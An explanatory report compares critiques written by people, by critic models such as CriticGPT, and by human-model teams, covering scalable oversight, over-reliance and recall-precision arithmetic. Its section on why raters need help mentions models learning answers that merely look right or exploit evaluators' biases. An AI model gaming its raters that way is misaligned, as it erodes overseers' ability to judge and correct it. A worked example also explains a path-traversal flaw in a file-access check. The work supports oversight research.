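# Human-plus-model critique teams compared with people alone and models alone

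## Three ways to write a critique, and what counts as better

In research on supervising artificial intelligence, a critique is a written list of specific problems in an answer, each usually linked to a particular passage. A person can write one alone, and so can a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model trained or prompted to write critiques is called a critic model. A person can also work with a critic model, writing the final critique with the model's list in view. Researchers want to know whether such a team writes better critiques than the person or the model alone, because companies train language models on human judgements of their answers, and a judge who overlooks a flaw may reward it.

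### A flaw in a file-access function

A small programming task from the computer security study *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) shows what a critique does. Programmers were asked to write a Python function that takes a file's path (its address on the computer, such as `/safedir/notes.txt`) and opens the file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT's solution to CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to critique code.

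The solution looks sensible. It converts the requested path into a full, tidied path, does the same with `/safedir`, and then decides with one line:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

If the requested path does not begin with the characters `/safedir`, the function stops with an error. Otherwise it opens the file. The check does block one well-known trick, a path such as `/safedir/../secrets.txt`, where the two dots mean "go up one directory". The tidying step turns that path into `/secrets.txt`, which fails the check.

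There are two other ways around the test. It compares characters and ignores where a directory's name ends, so a file in a neighbouring directory called `/safedir_private` passes. A symbolic link, which is a file system entry that points somewhere else, can also pass if it is inside `/safedir` but leads out of it, because the link's own path begins correctly and the computer follows the link only when it opens the file.

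CriticGPT's main comment on that line was that the `startswith()` test is insecure because of symbolic links and similarly named directories, and that Python's `commonpath()` function or a more robust method would be better. The comment is useful mainly because a reader can check it in a few minutes by creating a directory called `/safedir_private` and seeing whether the test accepts it.

Python's official documentation for *os.path*, the module that contains these functions, supports the diagnosis. It warns that character-by-character matching is "not secure" for finding a shared directory and recommends `commonpath()` instead. But the proposed repair is incomplete. ChatGPT tidied the paths with `abspath()`, which works only on the text of a path, and resolving symbolic links requires `realpath()`. Switching to `commonpath()` alone would block `/safedir_private` but not the symbolic links.

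Professional programmers make the same mistakes. NVD's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the prefix error in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes the symbolic-link route in the same server. Both flaws have a severity score of 7.3, or "high".

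### Why raters need help

Many language models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and rate them. A reward model then learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgements therefore determine what the language model is trained to produce. A rater who tries the file-access function on an ordinary file will see it work and may well give it a high mark.

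Enough marks of that kind would teach a model to write code that merely looks right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an earlier OpenAI study of summaries, gave a similar risk as a reason to build critic models, since a model might learn answers that exploit evaluators' biases if they do not check carefully. Checking is also getting harder. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) attributes this to models becoming more accurate, which makes their mistakes subtler. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) adds that each new generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs, which people have to judge under time pressure.

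Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human supervision effective under these conditions, often by giving supervisors AI help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. Dario Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. It is unclear how far companies have adopted such methods. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its rating process, while *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

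Critique assistance rests on the assumption that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues state this assumption and give software bugs as their example. It seems safe for `/safedir_private`. It is weaker when a critic model makes an obscure claim about, say, a rarely used programming library, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that raters may struggle to check such claims. Critique would be only the first step in recursive reward modelling, a longer-range proposal in which people train a model on a helper task they can judge, use it to help them judge a harder task, and repeat.

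### Person, model and team

A full comparison applies three conditions to the same answers. In the first, a person reads the request and the answer and writes a critique without a critic model, though they may have reference manuals and be able to run code. In the second, the critic model writes the critique and nobody edits it. In the third, the team condition, a person writes the final critique while looking at the model's output. Other people then grade all the critiques, ideally without knowing where each came from and without grading their own.

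How the person sees the model's output is a design choice. McAleese and colleagues pre-filled the reviewer's answer box with the model's critique, and the reviewer could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. A reviewer who does nothing submits the model's critique unchanged, so any difference between the team's critique and the model's comes from the person. A researcher can count the deletions and additions. Reading the model's comments may also change what the person looks for next, which these counts don't measure.

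Studies often omit the model-alone condition. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used an automated pipeline to gather 1,955 measured differences between people working with and without generative AI, across many kinds of task. Only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

### What makes a critique good

Graders can ask whether a critique leaves out anything important and whether it includes anything it shouldn't. A critique is comprehensive if it leaves out no clear and severe problem. A critique of the file-access function that discussed only its error messages would not be comprehensive, even if it were accurate.

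There are two kinds of unwanted material. One is the hallucinated problem, a reported flaw that does not exist in the work. McAleese and colleagues give an example from a CriticGPT critique of an encryption function. They note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but do not mark which. One comment objects that the code ignores the authentication tag, a piece of data that lets the receiver detect tampering. That is a real fault under the grading rules of Perry and colleagues. The other specific comment, about the name under which the code loads its encryption library, is more likely to be the hallucination, but a reviewer would need to know that library to be sure. A false claim takes up the reviewer's time even if they end up rejecting it.

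A nitpick is a true complaint that is too small to be useful. Another of CriticGPT's complaints was that the file-access function opens files only for reading. This is true, but the task did not require writing to files. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of the issues it raised besides the security hole.

Two measures from information retrieval make these ideas countable:

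- Precision is the number of true claims in a critique divided by the number of all its claims.
- Recall is the number of real problems that the critique names divided by the number of real problems in the work.

Suppose a program has four real problems, two of them severe. One critique makes six claims. It correctly identifies three of the problems, including both severe ones, but its other three claims are wrong, so its precision is 3/6 and its recall is 3/4. A second critique names only the two severe problems, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/4. Both are comprehensive, since neither omits a severe problem, but most readers would probably prefer the second. Nitpicks are true, so they don't lower precision in this strict sense, and a study has to count them separately. McAleese and colleagues define precision more loosely to include avoiding nitpicks.

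Their graders answered questions on a seven-point scale rather than counting claims one by one. The questions included whether a critique had missed a clear and severe problem and whether it contained at least one fake problem. The "at least one" wording penalizes long critiques. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with two claims will contain a false one 19% of the time and a critique with eight claims 57% of the time, although the expected precision is 90% in both cases. A team would therefore score better on this question by deleting comments at random.

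Recall poses a different difficulty because nobody has a complete list of the real problems in a piece of work. Researchers get around this with planted flaws, which are errors they add on purpose. Graders then check whether the critique mentions each one. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a person planting an error may not choose the kind that a language model makes.

No single measure determines which critique is better. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that contains two minor quibbles and no errors. The first is partly wrong but arguably more useful. For training, the right balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms would be whichever produces the best final model, but finding it would require a separate round of rating and training for each balance. They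 judged that experiment too expensive, so how to weigh a missed flaw against a false alarm remains unknown.

### Beating the person and beating both

"Does the team do better?" can mean two things, and reports often merge them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate human augmentation, where the combination outperforms the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. If H, M and T are the scores of the unassisted person, the model and the team on some measure where higher is better, the definitions are:

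- augmentation: T > H
- synergy: T > H and T > M

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses the same two conditions for decisions, but with the probability that the final decision is correct instead of the score.

Synergy implies augmentation, but not the reverse. If the person finds four of ten flaws, the model seven and the team six, the team has beaten the person, and a study without a model-alone condition would report a success. But anyone who only wanted to find flaws would have done better to use the model's critique alone. When the model is the stronger critic, augmentation is very easy to achieve, because a reviewer can do it by submitting the model's pre-filled critique unchanged.

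Augmentation is still useful to measure in settings where, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A person will make the final judgement anyway, so it makes sense to ask whether AI help improves it. Oversight of AI is arguably such a setting, since part of its purpose is that people should not have to rely on models to judge models. But Vaccaro and colleagues also observe that most people who talk about the potential of combining humans and AI have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would use whichever of the two was better.

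Critiques are harder to compare because their quality has more than one measure. A team can be more comprehensive than the person and make fewer false claims than the model, yet still be less comprehensive than the model and less accurate than the person. The first two results therefore don't establish that the team is better than both. A fairer test for synergy is whether the team finds more real problems than the model does at the same rate of false claims. This test requires a model that can write both cautious and expansive critiques, so that a researcher can match its rate of false claims to the team's.

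### Over-reliance and its two errors

A team can do worse than its stronger member because the person over-relies on the model, following it where their own judgement would have been better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, someone who distrusts a tool may still accept its output to save time.

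Comparison with one's own judgement is part of the definition of over-reliance. One participant in the study by Perry and colleagues asked an AI assistant for a file-access function, received code that only checked whether the path started with `/safedir`, and submitted it. That was a bad outcome, but it was over-reliance only if the participant would have written something safer alone. An experimenter cannot observe what the same person would have written alone, and has to estimate it from a group that works without the assistant.

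Researchers who study automation distinguish two errors that follow from over-reliance. A commission error is accepting a false claim because the machine made it. An omission error is missing a real problem because the machine did not mention it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested for both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 medical students prescribe medicines for hypothetical patients in a simulated system, and each case included one medicine that was unsafe for the patient. In some cases the software gave no alert about that medicine and warned against a safe one instead. A student who then prescribed the unsafe medicine made an omission error, and a student who withheld the safe one made a commission error. Students also make mistakes unaided, so each student also worked through cases with no alerts, and only errors beyond that baseline count as evidence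 of over-reliance.

Both errors also occur in critique. A reviewer who leaves a hallucinated problem in a pre-filled critique makes a commission error, which lowers the team's precision. If CriticGPT had mentioned only the similarly named directories, a reviewer who would otherwise have thought of symbolic links might have agreed with the comment and moved on. That would be an omission error, which lowers recall. The opposite problem is under-reliance, such as when a reviewer deletes a true comment because they distrust the model.

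Commission errors are easier to study than omission errors because a grader can find the false claim in the finished critique. An omission error isn't visible there, so a researcher can detect it only by comparing what assisted and unassisted people notice in the same piece of work.

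## When a team can beat its stronger member: the arithmetic of deleting and adding

A person who edits a critic model's list can improve it by deleting false claims and by adding flaws that the critic missed. Deleting carries a risk, because the person may throw out true comments as well. A small calculation shows how these changes have to balance for the team to come out ahead. It is this report's own illustration, with round numbers picked for convenience, and it needs four quantities:

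- m is the share of the real flaws that the critic names.
- t is the share of those true comments that the person keeps.
- k is the share of the critic's false claims that the person keeps.
- a is the share of the flaws missed by the critic that the person finds and adds.

The real flaws in the team's critique are the ones that the critic named and the person kept, plus the ones that the person added:

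team recall = mt + (1 − m)a

The critic's own recall is m, so the team has the higher recall only if

(1 − m)a > m(1 − t)

The left side is what the person adds, and the right side is what the person wrongly deletes. Neither side contains k, so deleting false claims cannot raise recall. A person who only deletes can at best match the critic's recall.

A similar rule applies to decisions with a single right answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* proves it for teams that always keep a verdict the person and the AI agree on. If the AI is more accurate than the person, such a team beats both members exactly when the person overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly. In one of the paper's clinical examples, radiologists classified knee scans with advice from a simulated AI. They overruled the AI 440 times and were right 202 of those times. Their final decisions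 were 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

Shi and colleagues call the two sides of this balance opportunity and risk. In their safety-related tasks, groups of unassisted people were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of items, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. Replacing every model answer with the people's answer would therefore have lowered accuracy, but always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy 12.7 points above the model's alone.

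A critique is more forgiving than a verdict, because it can lose a true comment and still improve overall by losing several false ones.

### Ten real flaws and four false claims

Suppose a piece of work has ten real flaws. The critic names six of them (m = 0.6) and also makes four false claims, so its recall and precision are both 0.60. The person keeps 90% of the true claims (t = 0.9) and 30% of the false ones (k = 0.3). On average, that leaves 5.4 true claims and 1.2 false ones. Suppose also that everything the person adds is true.

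If the person hardly searches beyond the list and finds only 5% of the four missing flaws (a = 0.05), they add 0.2 flaws. The team's recall is 0.56, slightly below the critic's, but its precision rises to 0.82. If the person searches as they would unassisted and finds 30% of the missing flaws (a = 0.3), they add 1.2 flaws. Recall is then 0.66 and precision 0.85, so the team beats the critic on both.

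The person deletes the same comments in both cases, so the whole difference comes from searching. The low value of a is plausible because McAleese and colleagues report that reviewers with pre-filled critiques added comments less often than they removed them.

Some real critics have a recall near 0.6. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025), which looks for mistakes in published AI papers, found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of papers, human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, a precision of 83.2%, which is much higher than in the illustration.

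### The unfiltered pool

A simpler way to combine a person and a critic is to have each write a list without seeing the other's, then join the two lists, removing only duplicates. The combined list's recall is m + (1 − m)a, which is 0.72 when a = 0.3. Its precision is 0.64 if the person makes no false claims.

| | Real flaws named | False claims | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
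| Critic alone | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Team, hardly searching | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Team, searching fully | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Unfiltered pool | 7.2 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

For the same a, the pool's recall exceeds the team's by m(1 − t), here 0.06, because nobody deletes true comments from the pool. The gap widens to 0.16 if a person who would have searched fully alone hardly searches (a = 0.05) after seeing the critic's list. The pool is therefore hard to beat on recall but easy to beat on precision. A team whose recall beats the critic's but not the pool's has benefited from having two reviewers, but they would have found more by working separately.

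In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (Campos, Marques and Nakamura, 2025), four specialists and two AI models looked for usability problems in a software prototype. The models found many new defects but produced more false positives and duplicate reports than the specialists. Combining the specialists' findings with the models' gave the best results, though the evidence comes from a single prototype.

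A second AI reviewer can also supply the other list, probably at lower cost than a person. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found a combined 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, raised the figure to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The same doubt applies to adding a person's list, so a study of its value would ideally compare it with a second list from a strong model.

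### A stronger critic is harder to beat

Rearranging the recall condition gives the value of a at which the team only equals the critic:

break-even a = m(1 − t) / (1 − m)

With t fixed at 0.9, the break-even value is 0.15 for a critic with m = 0.6, 0.40 at m = 0.8 and 0.90 at m = 0.9. It rises steeply because a better critic leaves the person more true comments to delete by mistake and fewer flaws to find. Out of ten flaws, a critic with m = 0.9 finds nine, and the person wrongly deletes 0.9 of those on average. To make up the loss, the person has to find the one remaining flaw nine times in ten. Above m = 0.91, the team finds fewer flaws than the critic alone, even if the person finds every flaw the critic missed.

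Deleting more carefully helps. If the person still finds 30% of what a critic with m = 0.9 misses, the team has higher recall than the critic alone as long as the person wrongly deletes fewer than one in thirty of the critic's true comments.

Current critics catch more than enough errors for this to matter. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research papers and found that the best AI reviewer, built on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. A person who keeps 90% of its correct detections (t = 0.9) must find 25% of the errors it missed (a = 0.25) to match its recall. Pooling the detections of six models raised recall to 83.3%, and at the same t, a person editing the pooled list would need to find half of the errors the models missed.

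The clinical examples in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* fit this pattern. Synergy appeared only in the three of seven studies where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. The paper calls this a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI suppresses people's corrections. Some of this pattern would appear even if clinicians behaved the same way in every study, because a more accurate AI leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule. Seven studies, several with simulated AI advice, can't separate the two explanations.

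The value of m also depends on which flaws count. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months and asked AI agents to find them in the earlier code. The best configuration found 20.8%, which would put the break-even a below 0.03. But AI judges, whose verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's, confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real bugs, so most of the flaws the agents found were not ones that the maintainers went on to fix. Planted errors may bias m the other way. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to write theirs, and they warn that language models may notice such errors easily.

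### The price of a false claim

The team that hardly searches has lower recall than the critic and higher precision, so which is better depends on how bad a false claim is. Let c be the cost of one false claim, measured in missed flaws:

loss = missed flaws + c × false claims

The critic alone misses four flaws and makes four false claims, for a loss of 4 + 4c. The team that hardly searches has a loss of 4.4 + 1.2c. It beats the critic when c is above 1/7, so even a person who adds almost nothing is useful if a false claim does more than a seventh of the harm of a missed flaw. The team that searches fully has a loss of 3.4 + 1.2c and beats the critic for any value of c. The pool has a loss of 2.8 + 4c, the lowest of all when c is below about 0.21.

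False claims can also count so heavily that the person does better without the critic. The unassisted person misses seven flaws and, by assumption, makes no false claims. The person alone therefore does better than the team that hardly searches once c exceeds about 2.2, and better than the team that searches fully once c exceeds 3. So on this measure, the team that hardly searches achieves synergy only when c is between 1/7 and about 2.2.

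These thresholds depend on how many false claims there are to delete. The checker in *To Err Is Human* had 83.2% precision, and at that rate six true comments would come with only about 1.2 false ones. The team that hardly searches would then beat the critic only if c exceeded 0.47. A person who only filters helps less as critics become more precise.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation for OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The value of a reported bug is the probability that the report is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of having a person verify it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. For reviews that developers read, OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. For automated checks during training,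 it tolerated over-sensitivity. So c is probably high in the first setting and low in the second, where having a person filter the reports might do more harm than good. Nobody seems to have measured c for critiques that help human raters.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes a person can set t and k separately, but in practice a suspicious reader deletes more true comments as well as more false claims. If a stricter person keeps only 10% of the false claims but also only 70% of the true comments, the break-even a against a critic with m = 0.6 rises from 0.15 to 0.45. If both people hardly search, the stricter one does better only when c exceeds 1.5. Someone who deletes at random has t equal to k, which lowers recall without changing the precision of the remaining list.

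If we ignore the time spent on checking, the loss formula implies that a person should keep a comment when its probability of being true is above c/(1 + c), which is one in eight when c = 1/7 and one in two when c = 1. Where false claims do little harm, a person who deletes every comment they can't confirm is therefore deleting too many.

Time spent checking the critic's ten comments can't be spent searching, so a person with a fixed hour may have to choose between a better t and k and a higher a. If c = 1, the team that hardly searches has a loss 2.4 lower than the critic's, so the person's work is worthwhile only if the time needed to check one comment is worth less than about a quarter of a missed flaw.

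Weighting flaws by severity could reverse the result on recall. The team that hardly searches loses 0.6 of a flaw through wrong deletions and gains 0.2 through additions. If the added flaws matter more than three times as much as the deleted ones, the team does better on the weighted count despite its lower recall. This might well happen when people delete true but minor complaints and add only serious problems.

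Flaws also differ in difficulty, and the ones that one critic misses are likely to be hard for other reviewers too. The six models tested by Nguyen and colleagues each caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have caught over 99%, but they caught 83.3%. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, groups of unassisted people also did worse on the items that the model got wrong, answering 36.7% of them correctly compared with 62.5% of all items. If a person who finds 30% of all flaws suffered a proportional drop, *a* would be about 0.18, barely above the break-even value of 0.15. The people in Shi's experiments gave verdicts rather than critiques, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

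But differences in what people and models look for raise *a*. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. People more often pointed out what was missing from a file, while the AI concentrated on formatting and broken references. For such omissions, *a* could be far above 0.3, even if it is close to zero for an obscure error in a formula.

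## Finding flaws in summaries: the OpenAI study of 2022

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues published the first large test of whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. They used summaries and compared critiques written by people alone with those written by human-plus-model teams, but did not include models alone in the comparison. The study came out some months before ChatGPT, so its models were far weaker than today's.

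### Six versions of one task

Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage, such as "What does the text say about Andrew Timothy Birkin's character?" The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. For this experiment the researchers chose long passages, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, because they expected help to make more difference with these.

Every question had three summaries. The model wrote one. One of OpenAI's paid contractors wrote an honest one, then a misleading one with a deliberately hard-to-detect flaw, along with a critique describing that flaw. Two reviewers worked on each summary, one with the model's help and one without it. None of the six reviewers for each question had seen the passage before.

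All six had the same instructions, which were to write as many different critiques as they could think of, with no time limit, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They gave each critique a category and one of four severity levels, from minor to critical, and rated the summary from 1 to 7.

The assisted reviewers also saw critiques by the same model that had produced the model-written summary. The model generated eight critiques per summary at different randomness settings. The researchers removed duplicates, ranked the rest by the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find each one helpful, and displayed that estimate beside each critique. Reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list, where they could edit it.

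Reviewers in the 2022 study had to click to include anything the model wrote, so a reviewer who ignored the model submitted none of its text. In the later CriticGPT experiments, the model's critique was already in the answer box and was submitted unless the reviewer removed it. Requiring a click probably makes it less likely that a false claim from the model ends up in the final critique.

### More critiques in about the same time

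Assisted reviewers found about 50% more critiques, and they found more on all three kinds of summary.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries: share criticized at all | 54% | 78% |
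| Model's summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The question about Birkin shows how the model's critiques could help a reviewer. The misleading summary included a claim that he had moved into a silver bus. The unassisted reviewer wrote only that the summary misconstrued "certain details of the text" and rated it 5. The assisted reviewer adopted the model's comment that the text doesn't mention this move, and rated the summary 3.

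Assisted reviewers took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted reviewers wrote in total. Subtracting the adopted critiques from the assisted reviewers' total leaves about half as many self-written critiques as unassisted reviewers produced. Assisted reviewers may still have searched as much, because a reviewer who had already noticed a flaw could select it from the model's list instead of writing it out.

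Seeing critiques hardly changed how long reviewers took. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of model critiques shown. Reviewers found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes with no critiques, 1.06 in 5.8 minutes with four, and 1.31 in 6.3 minutes with eight. The second four critiques helped nearly as much as the first four, so showing more than eight might have helped further.

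Most of the extra critiques were minor, and most concerned something the summary had left out. Assisted reviewers also submitted more critiques that were major or critical, and modestly more about inaccuracies. The researchers described some of the assisted reviewers' critiques as fairly unimportant or nitpicky.

The lower ratings matter because RLHF uses ratings for training. The critiques changed people's opinion of the summaries, but the new opinion was not necessarily more accurate, since someone who has just read eight critiques may also give a good summary a lower rating.

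### What the planted flaws can test

A higher count of critiques is weak evidence by itself, because a reviewer could raise it by accepting everything the model wrote. The planted flaws are a partial check on this. The contractor who planted the flaw read the other reviewers' critiques, recorded whether any described that flaw, and judged whether each remaining critique was valid.

Assisted reviewers found the planted flaw 18 percentage points more often than unassisted reviewers. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. Assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

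This result doesn't fully rule out that reviewers accepted the model's critiques uncritically, because a reviewer who adopted all eight would also "find" the planted flaw whenever it was on the list. The share of valid critiques is better evidence against this, since indiscriminate acceptance would normally lower that share, and it barely changed. Reviewers were also clearly selective, as the published figures imply that they submitted about 1.4 critiques per misleading summary, including their own, after seeing up to eight from the model.

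Because the total number of critiques rose while the invalid share stayed about the same, people also made more false claims. The same figures imply about 0.4 invalid critiques per misleading summary with help and 0.2 without. Recall rose and precision stayed about the same, but the number of false claims increased by roughly 70%.

Some adopted critiques were also partly right. In another published sample, the planted error was the claim that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents crimes by judges. An assisted reviewer used the model's comment unedited, which said that the ministry is not responsible for preventing crimes by "the judges and ministry staff". This catches the error, but the contractor's honest summary had listed ministry staff among the ministry's responsibilities, so the comment also seems to deny something true. A grader who checks only for the planted error would count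 the critique as a success.

Omissions could be harder to catch. One misleading summary left out that a division of the Isle of Man Treasury has almost 50 responsibilities. Neither the unassisted reviewer nor the assisted one noticed, and the assisted one instead adopted a comment that the model had scored at 0.04 for helpfulness.

The validity check covers only the misleading summaries, in which people had planted flaws. The model's summaries matter most for supervising a model, but they had no planted flaws, so there is no equivalent evidence on whether the extra criticisms of them were valid.

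### The missing model-alone condition

Saunders and colleagues did not grade the model's eight critiques separately. Their experiment therefore shows that people found more flaws with the model's help than without it, but it can't show whether people and the model together did better than the model alone.

A separate test hints that the team would have beaten the model alone. For summaries in which reviewers had already found flaws, people judged individual model critiques helpful substantially less often than human-written ones. If the person was the stronger critic, a team that beat the person would have beaten the model too. But that test scored critiques one at a time, and eight mediocre critiques can together name more flaws than one good one, so the model's full list may have had higher recall than the team. The researchers released the critiques that reviewers saw, together with the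 planted flaws, so someone could still grade the lists and compare the model with the team.

The written critiques also seem to have left out some of what the model could detect. The researchers had the model score each summary for whether it contained any flaw. This score worked better for picking the better of two summaries than the model's written critiques did, even when a person judged how severe each critique was. It also separated honest from misleading summaries better than the model's ratings of its own critiques did. The model may have detected flaws it couldn't describe, or it may have picked up irrelevant cues, such as a careless contractor's writing style.

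The critic's training also limits the result. The model was trained only to imitate more than 15,000 critiques by the same pool of contractors who took part in the experiment. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make their contractors more careful, and they thought it unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. Its help may have resembled a second opinion from a colleague. No condition paired two people, so we don't know whether a colleague would have helped as much.

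The task was also easy. It took people about ten minutes at most, and they could check any claim against the passage. The researchers call their results a proof of concept for harder tasks, where people can't simply read the source again.

### An abandoned test of choosing between summaries

Saunders and colleagues first tried an experiment that was closer to how RLHF works. Reviewers compared summaries, with or without critiques, and the researchers measured how often the reviewers' choices agreed with those of a group of five unassisted people.

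Critiques made the reviewers faster. Critiques written by people also made them significantly more accurate by this standard, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small and within the noise. The researchers dropped the task because detecting an effect would have taken much more effort and labelling. They moved to critique writing partly because they expected an effect to be easiest to measure there.

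The study shows that people list more flaws with a model's help, but not that they choose the better summary more often, and reward models learn from those choices. The null result on choices is weak evidence that help makes no difference, because the choices were checked against the judgments of five unassisted people. If all five missed a flaw, an assisted reviewer who caught it would have been counted as wrong.

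### Later tests with lists of possible errors

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), the closest later study, has something like a model-alone condition. It examined 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. Three freelancers checked every summary sentence by sentence without help. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, labelled each summary and discussed their disagreements. Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors from GPT-4 and explained why they agreed or disagreed with each one before giving a verdict. The study also tested several automatic methods. The best overall was FABLES, which splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4 check them.

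The researchers merged the errors found by all three groups of people into a final answer key, which listed 60 summaries as flawed. They called 40 of these hard because at least one group had missed them.

| | Hard flawed summaries caught | Sound summaries wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers alone | 37.5% | 0% | 79.2% |
| Experts alone | 57.5% | 0% | 85.8% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 75.0% | 42% | 70.8% |
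| FABLES (automatic) | 52.5% | 28% | 65.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed. The assisted freelancers caught twice as many hard cases as the unassisted ones, and more than the experts did. Six flawed summaries were caught only by the assisted group. In one of these summaries, the same man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story one man rejects her and his husband insults her.

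The assisted workers also raised many false alarms. Subbiah and colleagues write that these workers were "highly influenced by the model suggestions". However, the table exaggerates the contrast with the unassisted groups. It shows zero false alarms for those groups because the researchers accepted every error they reported. The researchers did review the assisted group's errors and threw out the bad ones.

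FABLES also can't serve as the model-alone version of GPT-4's list. The prompt for the list required GPT-4 to name a possible inconsistency in every summary, so anyone who accepted the list unedited would have flagged all 96. The assisted workers cut the false-alarm rate from 100% to 42%, so they did filter the list, though not very well.

In a smaller trial in the same study, on 33 summaries, four freelancers read a critique by Claude, Anthropic's model, before judging each summary. They caught 2 of the 15 hard cases, while freelancers who judged whole summaries unaided caught 5 and those with GPT-4's list caught 11. The critique's format may explain the poor result. In the published example, Claude's critique correctly identified an error but called it minor and concluded that the summary was otherwise consistent. A reader who trusts that conclusion may stop looking for errors. But the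 evidence is thin, because the assisted and unaided readers differed by only three summaries, and the list and the critique came from different models and prompts.

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repaired an existing dataset by having GPT-4o list as many possible errors as it could and then removing the false ones themselves. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had judged consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors. Nobody reread the summaries without help for comparison, so part of the gain may come from checking them a second time.

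The same study then tested models alone against the enlarged list. The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.66. Of the 150 GPT-4o misses that the researchers examined, 102 were true statements that the source text didn't contain, such as the name of an asteroid. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false details. A person who doesn't already know the asteroid's name may well notice that the source never gives it, so people could plausibly add this kind of flaw to a model's list.

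The order of work could also matter. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two annotators labelled each summary's sentences before reviewing possible errors flagged with the help of five models. This order keeps the benefit of an independent search, but the study used it to build a dataset and did not compare it with alternatives.

### Showing people the evidence instead

A model can also help by pointing to relevant passages, without saying what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotes to their critiques. Reviewers found no more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest stretches of text shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

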